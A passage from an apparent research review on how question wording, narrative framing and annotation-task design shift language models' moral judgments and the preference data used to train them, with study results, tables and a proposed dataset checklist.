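A model that always chooses "(B)" can appear to have values if the scenarios aren't balanced. For example, if "(B)" saves the larger group in 60% of scenarios, the model will save the larger group 60% of the time, which looks like a preference for saving more people. Takemoto's scenarios spread the characteristics unevenly across the labels. When Oh and Demberg balanced them, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions.

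Both people and models are sensitive to the form of a question, but not always to the same features. Oh and Demberg discuss research by Tjuatja and colleagues in which typos and scrambled letters changed models' survey answers, though such errors are known not to affect people's answers. Testing models only for human biases would therefore miss some of the ways their answers can go wrong.

### Disagreeing with both sides

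Some people tend to agree with whatever they are asked, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this in models and found that they tended to answer "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

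Elkins and Chun tested something similar by putting "should" or "should not" into a proposal. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. He has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second as endorsing the robbery.

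Across all the dilemmas, four small open-weight models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the act 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% when it used "should not". The same change in wording raised endorsement from 25% to 34% among eight American commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and lowered it from 37% to 21% among four models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. In the robbery dilemma, it raised the American models' endorsement from 40% to 98%.

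The results don't show that these models nearly always recommend robbery when told not to. Two people coded 198 of the responses, reading the explanations as well as the one-word decisions. They found that 39 of the 102 responses the scoring rule had counted as endorsements were not endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the explanation opposed the act. When a model writes "disagree" and then explains why robbery is wrong, it is probably disagreeing with the robbery rather than with the sentence.

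The human coding also changes the overall result. When the coded responses are weighted to represent all the responses, genuine support for the acts is 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". This fairly small drop contrasts with the large rise in the small models, though the 34% is uncertain because the sample contained few responses to the plain "should" version. Someone could coherently reject both proposals by thinking that the act is permissible but not required, but only one of the 198 responses expressed this view, so it explains very little here.

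A second audit by the same researchers, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covered 23 models and 39,975 decisions. It asked the models to think through the ethics before deciding and found much the same pattern, with a rise from 29% to 80% in small open models and from 25% to 40% in American commercial ones. It used the same 14 dilemmas and many of the same models, so it does not independently confirm the first audit. Across four wordings of each dilemma, a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates differed by an average of 52 percentage points, but two of the wordings do more than add a "not". For example, "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store" also draws attention to the daughter.

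### Is it the word, its position or the verdict?

When a model answers "no" to both versions of a question, it may favor the word "no", favor whichever option comes last, or reject whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities. The study covered ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, using 20 established moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million questions.

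Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. Half of the questions listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first. If a model's lean towards one answer reverses when the order does, the cause is the answer's position. If it doesn't, the cause is either the word or the verdict it expresses. To separate these, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and had each label stand for "yes" and "no" equally often. Any remaining lean towards affirming or rejecting the proposal can't come from the words "yes" and "no".

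Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall lean, which was towards "no". It scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means the answer depends entirely on the form of the question. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no detectable preference for rejecting proposals.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its overall lean on yes-or-no questions was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But with neutral labels, it leaned towards affirming the proposal by +0.42, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. In the yes-or-no version, a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have cancelled out.

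The lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of language models. Every configuration Huang tested had at least one measurable lean, although with so many measurements some may be due to chance. The type of lean varied, and newer models were not consistently better. These tests date from mid-2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so the exact figures may be out of date.

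Reasoning before answering usually reduced these effects, but not all of them. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall lean 0.70 closer to zero. In GPT-5.6-Luna, higher reasoning settings barely changed the overall lean but reduced the hidden lean towards affirming from +0.42 to +0.22. Elkins and Chun also found that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less sensitive to wording, with an average swing of 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary version.

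#### Why close cases show more bias

The size of a lean also depends on how close the dilemma is for the model. Huang had models rate each option on numerical scales to estimate their stance θ, from −1 to +1, without using a yes-or-no question. A simple formula then describes how the form of the question changes the answer:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

P is the probability that the model endorses an option. m is the shift caused by the form of the question, added in one form and subtracted in the other, and s measures how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. When s is small, even a weak stance puts P close to 0 or 1.

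Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model's stance is balanced (θ = 0), it will endorse the option 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other. If it strongly favours the option (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The push is the same size in both cases, but it changes the answer less often when the stance is strong. Likewise, people's majorities on lopsided questions are harder to overturn.

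A test with only easy cases will therefore make a model look more robust than it is. In Huang's data, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning showed almost no lean towards either word, although 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash also leaned little overall, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and according to the fitted formula, its small overall lean resulted from two large pushes in opposite directions.

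Huang also asked the models to state their decision in their own words, and had two other models classify the answers. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions correlated strongly with the numerical ratings (median 0.87). On these dilemmas at least, most models seem to have a fairly stable stance that yes-or-no questions measure badly. This is more encouraging than Oh and Demberg's results, though Huang varied only the form of the question, not the story.

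### Telling the same story differently

Real users write whole accounts of what happened rather than just choosing between "approve" and "oppose". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how much the way an account is told affects a model's judgment. The researchers collected 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also decline to give a verdict.

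Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. The table shows how often the model's verdict differed from its usual verdict on the original post.

| Model | Posts with different verdicts in three identical runs | Flip rate, surface edits | Flip rate, changed point of view |
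|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

The left-hand column measures the models' own inconsistency, as asking people the same question twice would. It ranges from 4% to 13%, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had little effect beyond it. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits, because a post counts as inconsistent if any of three runs differs, whereas the flip rate compares one new answer with the usual one. If a model alternates between two verdicts, one new answer differs from the usual one only about one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs disagree. Inconsistency alone would therefore produce a flip rate of roughly 3% to 6% across the four models, so the surface edits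 probably had a small effect. Some of that effect may be reasonable, since removing a sentence can remove a fact.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, well above any estimate of the noise. In 38% of dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, and verdicts were more likely to flip on posts where a model already gave varying answers. This fits Huang's finding that the form of a question matters most in close cases.

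No one gave these rewritten stories to people, so we don't know whether people would judge them more consistently. We can't use the 14% of human verdicts that reversed in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest as a comparison, because those participants judged different dilemmas on a different scale, with a week between their two judgments.

#### Which changes should affect the verdict?

A change of point of view can carry information even if the events stay the same. People who describe their own quarrels often leave out facts that make them look bad, so a sensible reader may trust a first-person account less than an apparently neutral one. A model can also recognise the forum from its jargon. Most posts there end with the verdict that the other party was at fault, so a model that recognises the forum might favour that verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly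 change how responsible someone seems or how clear their intentions are. The 24.3% therefore reflects sensitivity to both form and context, in unknown proportions.

Another set of edits, meant to persuade the models, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Some of these edits plainly added evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a new fact about the narrator, and a judge would be wrong to ignore it. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence, but it still counts if those people know the situation.

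The models' response to a narrator who simply claims to be innocent is harder to justify. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally said nobody was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was wrong, three of the models switched to blaming him. The new sentence added no information about what he had done. It might reveal something about his attitude, but he had ended the original post with a question mainly because the forum requires one.

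Across the whole dataset, such claims of innocence raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A developer would have trouble writing a rule to correct this, because telling a model to ignore how people talk about themselves would also remove its sensitivity to genuine remorse, which many people think should affect how much someone is blamed.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured ways of asking a model to choose a verdict from a list. One asked for the verdict and then an explanation, one reversed the order, and one moved the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. On a sample of 1,200 stories, the three methods agreed only 67.6% of the time. Asking for an explanation first might reasonably change a verdict by making the model consider more, but where an instruction appears has no bearing on who was at fault.

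Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say the way of asking mattered more than anything else they tested. That may be true, but their numbers exaggerate the difference. They chose the 1,200 stories so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. Verdicts blaming the other party, the most stable kind, therefore made up only a quarter of the sample, compared with 56% of the original data. Across all four ways of asking, including one with no instructions, about 80% of the less stable verdicts changed at least once, compared with 40.5% of those blaming the other party. The average is about 71% for an equal mix of the four kinds, but would be about 58% for the original mix.

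The version with no instructions is closest to how people use chatbots. Given only the story, the models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to choose a verdict before explaining it. They often offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a judgment. A separate model translated these replies into verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time, so the figures are rough. Still, a developer who measures a model's values with a list of verdicts may learn little about what it tells users.

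### Where the biases come from

A framing effect in a language model could come from any stage of its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune it to behave as a chatbot, usually by training it first on example answers, which is called instruction tuning, and then on preference data.

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed either the strong omission bias or the lean towards "no", and it showed both. Something about making Llama 3.1 into a chatbot probably produced these biases, since fine-tuning did not produce them in Centaur. Dolan quotes Maier's explanation that they came from training the model on what the company and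 its users considered good behaviour.

The comparison doesn't fully support that explanation. Chatbot training includes both example answers and preference data, and the study doesn't show which was responsible. It also covers only one family of models.

A pretrained model's answers may also be erratic because it hasn't learned to answer questions, and erratic answers can hide a bias. In Huang's formula, a push of m = 0.2 on a balanced dilemma produces a gap of 46 percentage points when s is 0.2, but only 5 points when s is 2. Fine-tuning could therefore expose an existing bias by making the model's answers less erratic. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure both m and s before and after fine-tuning.

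Experiments on the open models OLMo-7B and T5-11B give some evidence that biases start before instruction tuning. Researchers took models with different patterns of bias and fine-tuned each one on the instruction data originally used for the other. The biases mostly stayed with the pretrained model instead of moving with the instruction data, so pretraining was the main cause. Random differences between training runs made a small contribution. This design is stronger than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because both models can follow instructions equally well.

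The two results may not conflict. The swapping experiments concerned cognitive biases in general, many of which appear in the human-written text that models learn from. A lean towards "no" in moral advice is more likely to be specific to chatbots, which companies train to be cautious. The experiments also swapped instruction data, so they don't show what effect preference data might have. It seems likely that pretraining supplies many human-like biases and that chatbot training can strengthen them or add others, but nobody has yet traced a moral framing effect through every stage of training.

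### What would show that a model inherited an effect?

Even if preference data caused the lean towards "no", the annotators need not share it. They compare two chatbot replies rather than answer the dilemma themselves. They may prefer replies that sound careful, and careful replies may often begin with "no". The model would then learn to say "no" from people who would have answered consistently if asked what they would do.

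The table shows how researchers could distinguish this from other explanations. A "shift" means that the judgment changes with the wording.

| Possible origin | Does the pretrained model shift? | Do the annotators' own answers shift? | Do the annotators' ratings of replies shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Yes | Either | Either |
| Example answers in instruction tuning | No | Either | Either |
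| Annotators' own framing effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators' taste in replies | No | No | Yes |
| The reward model or the optimisation | No | No | No |

Only an effect with the pattern in the third row is inherited from annotators in the full sense. Researchers would also have to check that the effect was absent after instruction tuning and appeared only when training on preference data began. An effect could also have more than one cause.

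The tendency to answer "no" doesn't fit that row well, because people in the studies by Cheung and colleagues hardly showed it. Omission bias fits better, since people have it too and the pretrained model didn't show it strongly. But a tendency to give cautious replies would also favour advice to do nothing, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Optimisation could in principle turn a very small human effect into a large one. On a balanced question, people's 4.6-point gap is a split of 52.3% to 47.7%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.09 under the logistic choice rule with β = 1. A chatbot that behaved as if β were 7.6 would turn the same reward gap into a split of 67% to 33%, a gap as large as the most affected model's. This assumes that people's small gap also favours "no".

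Such strong optimisation would affect everything else the model had learned, turning a human majority of 60% to 40%, for example, into 96% to 4%. Researchers could check whether a model exaggerates people's other preferences to the same degree. If it does, optimisation is a plausible cause, but if only the lean towards "no" has grown, another cause is more likely. Optimisation is also unlikely to explain why the models chose altruism 99.25% of the time when it required no action, because people were split about evenly on those questions and exaggerating an even split would leave it even.

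The best evidence that models inherit framing effects from annotators would come from changing the annotators' judgments and seeing whether the model changes too. Researchers could train two copies of one instruction-tuned model, one on the original preference data and the other on data in which the same annotators had seen both wordings together and settled on one verdict. If the original judgments caused the model's framing effect, the effect should be much smaller in the second copy, and it should shrink most on the dilemmas where the annotators had been most inconsistent. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, because random variation between runs can also change a model's biases. They would also need a control group of annotators who spent just as long on the task but saw only one wording, since extra thought alone might change the ratings.

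## How does the design of an annotation task change the values that are learned?

Researchers can test whether an annotation instrument affects a trained model by collecting the same judgments through several instruments and training a separate model on each set. Kern, Eckman and colleagues did this for hate speech in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023). They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

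| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for a whole batch of tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for a whole batch, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

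The highest rate of hate-speech labels is a quarter higher than the lowest. This difference is slightly under 0.2 standard deviations on the scale used earlier for framing effects, close to the corrected average of 0.22 for valence framing.

The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that some people ticked one box and moved on, although they could have ticked both. Or seeing the two categories together may have made people dwell on the difference. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Order may matter too, since people used the hate-speech label less often when that question came second. The gap was larger in an earlier experiment they describe, where annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came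 first and 39.3% when it came second.

### Do layout effects reach the trained model?

Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. They tested each classifier on new tweets with labels from all five layouts. The classifiers were about equally accurate. For hate speech, their balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

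Classifiers with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts, so it is more useful to measure how much they agree with each other. Kern and colleagues did this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On offensive language, alpha was 0.86 to 0.90 among the four classifiers trained on the other layouts, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between those four and the classifier trained on one-screen labels. Each layout had different annotators, so a change of annotators alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

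The evidence on hate speech is weaker. Agreement was between 0.75 and 0.84 for every pair of classifiers, and no layout stood out. Kern and colleagues didn't collect a second set of labels with the same layout, so we can't tell how much two classifiers trained on the same layout would have disagreed. The classifiers also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. The layouts may have affected how readily people applied a label more than which tweets they applied it to.

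None of the five layouts was clearly the best, and Kern and colleagues recommend using several in one dataset. They point out that if each tweet has a correct label, the layout effects are errors, but if several labels are equally valid, each layout defines a slightly different concept. A developer who trains a moderation system on labels from the one-screen layout teaches it that layout's version of the concept, probably without having chosen that version.

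### When language models do the labelling

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many new teams skip human preference data, which is expensive to collect, and use feedback from AI systems instead. That feedback still comes from an annotation task that someone has to design. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs varied whether a model answered the two questions together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

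A model given the same design three times was very consistent, with a median agreement of 0.91 on a scale like Krippendorff's alpha. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A developer who checks a labelling model only by rerunning it with the same design would miss the disagreement between designs.

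Reiter and colleagues also compared the models with the people in the 2023 experiment. They left out the designs that asked for confidence, because nobody had asked the people for it. Across designs, the share of hate-speech labels had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points for the models and 2.7 for the people. The comparison is rough because the two sets of designs were not identical.

A pilot study with people would not have predicted how the models responded. Asking both questions together lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 2.7. Showing six tweets at a time raised the rate of hate-speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. Asking for confidence, which developers might do to find uncertain labels, raised the rate of offensive-language labels by 2.3 points. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on these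 labels, so their results don't show how much of the variation a trained model would keep. But a developer can rerun a labelling model under many designs without recruiting a new group of people for each.

### Are annotators' answers preferences at all?

Layout effects would matter less if they only made it harder to measure a preference that annotators already had. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have one, and divide their responses into four types. They illustrate the types with cases from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. In each case, one person gave different scores to the same reply.

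| Type of response | What lies behind the answer | Example and scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
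| Measurement artifact | A misreading or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the instrument or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The types call for different responses from a developer. Someone who finds a neutral reply balanced on one day and evasive on another is weighing real considerations, so their answers carry some information, whereas a score for a greeting carries almost none. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency checks can't detect differences in interpretation. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look reliable while measuring different things.

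To see how common each type is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 such pairs among 683 candidates, or 20%. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed, so different scores may have been reasonable.

When the model also had to be the same, 44 cases remained. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These proportions are weak evidence about moral judgment, because 18 of the cases were greetings or similar small talk and only four involved contested values. All 18 small-talk cases were classified as non-attitudes, which was almost guaranteed because the main test for a non-attitude was whether the content gave anyone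 a plausible reason to have a preference.

#### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues tested for framing effects in PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot, from 0 for a question about the weather to 100 for a request for help with child trafficking. Ghafouri and colleagues used a measure of text similarity to find pairs of requests, and one researcher judged three of these pairs to be equivalent. Across the three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

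The results for each pair show that the 16.7% doesn't measure a framing effect.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The two versions of the app request had nearly the same average rating, so neither wording generally sounded worse, and the large differences between individual ratings must have mostly cancelled out. Those differences could be random inconsistency, which was common in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, or the wording could have affected people in opposite directions. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't have anyone rate an identical request twice in PluriHarms, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

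Only the reactor requests had clearly different averages, and it is debatable whether they are equivalent. One is for a way to increase the reactor's reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The other is for a plan to maximise power output, which might sound like it came from a reckless engineer rather than a saboteur. Measuring text similarity can't show whether such a difference matters morally. The two Goldman Sachs questions differ in content, since one is about senior executives in general and the other is about the chief executive. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they had few pairs and that their judgments of equivalence are open to dispute. Their follow-up survey had only 15 participants and two pairs, so it adds little evidence.

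#### Who counts as inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied in random groups of requests, and called the half of annotators with the higher ratios inconsistent. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

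People score worse on this measure when they distinguish mild cases from serious ones. Li and colleagues deliberately included both kinds of request, so someone who gives 10 to a cautious question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one will look inconsistent, though both ratings may be exactly what that person believes. Someone who reacts only to the topic and rates everything about self-harm at 80 will look very consistent.

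The top of the scale can also make strict annotators seem more consistent than they are. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five requests in a theme at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict annotator sees the same differences between them but finds each request 30 points worse. Since the scale stops at 100, the strict annotator's ratings are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance falls from 250 to 80, so the strict annotator seems about three times as consistent if the two annotators' ratings vary equally across random groups. Dividing by each person's usual variation protects against people who rate *everything* between 95 and 100, because they vary equally little everywhere, but not against people who reach the top only in serious themes. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from the scale.

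The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. In the simulation that Ghafouri and colleagues describe in detail, they drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote. Using only the consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two, in which case it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

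The simulation shows that a rule for excluding annotators can change what a system learns about harm. A developer who applied this rule would mostly select stricter people. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their examples from PRISM are better evidence for their general point, because a person who scores the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 is not reporting a stable preference.

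### Rating one act or comparing two

Annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms give scores, whereas most RLHF data consist of comparisons. For some moral cases these formats produce opposite answers, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 719 people judged two acts: killing one person directly to save many others, and killing one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but as better when they judged them side by side.

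The reversal also appeared when the same people made both kinds of judgment, so it didn't depend on using separate groups. One likely explanation is that the number saved means little to people until they have another number to compare it with, whereas direct killing is shocking on its own. In a third format, matching, people fill in a missing value, as in Slovic's road safety example. They favoured the direct killing more often when matching than when choosing or rating.

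A reward model would give the indirect killing the higher score if trained on separate ratings and the lower score if trained on comparisons.

To choose between comparisons and ratings, a developer can ask which is closer to the system's task. Comparisons are closer if the system has to recommend one of two policies, and ratings are closer if it reviews one post at a time. Comparisons also discard information that matters in moral cases. Choosing the less bad of two acts doesn't show whether that act was acceptable, so a reward model trained only on such choices learns a ranking with no line between right and wrong. Ratings can supply that line, though people use scales differently. For contested cases, it makes sense to collect both and look for places where the two resulting rankings disagree.

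### Describing an act or judging it

Developers sometimes ask annotators factual questions and later treat the answers as judgments about whether a rule was broken. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*. They asked some people whether images and comments had particular features, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. They showed other people a rule against those features and asked whether the same items broke it. The factual answers implied more violations than people found when they applied the rule themselves, and models trained on those answers predicted more violations than models trained on the direct judgments.

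People who know about a rule may consider whether a borderline case deserves the consequences, but someone who is only describing a dog has no reason to. The harsher model, trained on descriptions, would then accurately predict how people describe dogs but not how they would enforce the rule. Testing it against additional descriptive labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test would contain the same mistake.

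The same gap could affect much of the data used to make chatbots safe. Annotators in the experiment by Kern and colleagues said whether a tweet contained hate speech, not whether a platform should remove it. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. They disagreed about a request for the objects that the academic literature most often reports in self-harm incidents. An annotator might rate this request as very harmful because the subject is distressing, yet still want a chatbot to answer a nurse who asks. Ghafouri and colleagues, in their small survey, instead asked whether an accurate and helpful response would be harmful in the real world. A developer who wants to know when a chatbot should refuse a request has to ask annotators whether it should refuse.

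Descriptive labels can still be useful. A developer could collect the facts from one group and ask another group how the rule applies to those facts. This would separate disagreements about what happened from disagreements about what to do, which is hard with a single label for "harmful".

### When annotators have to choose

Oh and Demberg's self-driving car scenarios were based on the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world. Visitors could choose to spare the young or the old, for example, but couldn't say that age should make no difference. In a 2020 reply, *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray reported that when they added an option to treat the two groups equally, most people chose it.

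A forced choice can make a reward model learn a preference that most people don't hold. As a simplified example, suppose 80% of people think the car should ignore age, 15% would spare the young and 5% would spare the old. If the first group has to choose and 70% of them pick the young, the young are chosen 71% of the time (15% + 56%). Under the logistic choice rule with β = 1, a reward model would learn a gap of ln(71/29), or about +0.90, in favour of the young. That is nearly as large as the +0.94 gap in favour of the sure option in the lives-saved version of the disease problem.

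A defender of forced choice can reply that a car about to crash has to go somewhere. The equality option may also appeal because it is easy to approve of and avoids a painful decision. But even people who would spare a child in a single crash might not want engineers to write that preference into every car. Programming a car is closer to setting a policy, which is the subject of the equality option, than to choosing the outcome of one crash, as people do in the forced choice.

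A "no preference" button would solve only part of the problem. A person might press it because two outcomes are equally good, because a difference between them, such as age, shouldn't count, or because they can't decide. A reward model that treats all of these as ties would learn to score the two outcomes equally in each case. Moral annotation tasks need separate answers for these cases, because someone who thinks age shouldn't count has a firm moral view, while someone who can't decide may have none.

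### Instructions and training

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation. Developers collect and combine people's judgments, as survey researchers do, but they also usually tell annotators in advance what counts as good behaviour. The resulting data therefore mix the annotators' views with the developer's. D'Alonzo and colleagues also find that RLHF falls short of established survey standards, for instance in defining which population the annotators represent and checking that questions measure what they are supposed to.

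The criteria that labellers follow can determine which value prevails when two conflict. *Helpful or Safe?* reports a test of UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data. Two general-purpose reward models matched its choices between replies 73% and 75% of the time, but a scorer trained to assess safety matched them only 45% of the time, slightly less than chance. A developer who treats UltraFeedback's labels as a measure of overall quality is therefore adopting a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The test used 500 pairs and didn't vary the instructions, so it shows which way the labels lean but not which part of the annotation task's design caused this.

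In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's choices fit a choice rule, rather than find a rule that fits people better. Their participants compared short routes in a driving game where players lost one point for each move, earned one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching the goal.

Comparing such routes by the points collected so far can give a different result from comparing them by how good the driver's decisions were. Suppose the goal is six moves away. One driver makes three moves away from it and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. Another makes three moves towards it and scores −3. The first driver has more points but is now nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most 40. The second made better decisions, because they are three moves away and can still reach 44.

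In one experiment, the researchers displayed one of these measures beside each route. People's choices moved towards whichever measure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to apply one measure had a similar effect. The training still affected participants in a new game if they had learned to count points, but not if they had learned the harder method of judging decisions. Changing only the question had weaker effects, which were statistically significant in some settings but not others.

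Getting people to follow the rule that the learner assumed didn't always help it learn. People trained to count points made choices that fitted the points rule better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to comparatively poor play. So even in a game, a model can fit the data well without having learned the right thing.

The risk is greater for moral data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their values without changing the values themselves, and they could separate the two because they had taught everyone the point values. Nobody can give annotators the correct point values for lives, promises or fairness. A developer who trained annotators to compare expected deaths would remove the framing effect in the disease problem, but only by imposing the neutrality towards risk that Thoma warns about.

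Annotators' beliefs about the purpose of the task can also affect their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their judgments when they thought their answers would train an AI system, sometimes to teach it norms they didn't follow themselves. This may help a developer who wants to know how people think a machine *should* behave, but it is a problem for one who wants to predict what people would do.

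### A dataset that would let others measure framing effects

Later users can't check for any of these effects if the dataset doesn't record how developers collected it. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate replies and a label for the preferred one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect the data. Counterbalancing, which presents each case in every frame equally often, stops one frame from dominating the data. But nobody can calculate how much the frames affected people's judgments unless the dataset also records which frame each person saw.

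A dataset for measuring framing effects would need the following:

| What to collect or record | What later users can measure |
|---|---|
| The exact screen, instructions, question and answer options for every judgment | Effects of the annotation instrument |
| The cases each person saw earlier, and the position of each option | Order effects |
| A set of cases in at least two frames, with random assignment | The average framing effect |
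| A second judgment of some cases after a delay, half in the same frame and half in another | How many verdicts the frame changes beyond ordinary inconsistency |
| Separate ratings and side-by-side comparisons of the same acts | Reversals between formats |
| Descriptions of some cases from one group and verdicts from another | The gap between describing and judging |
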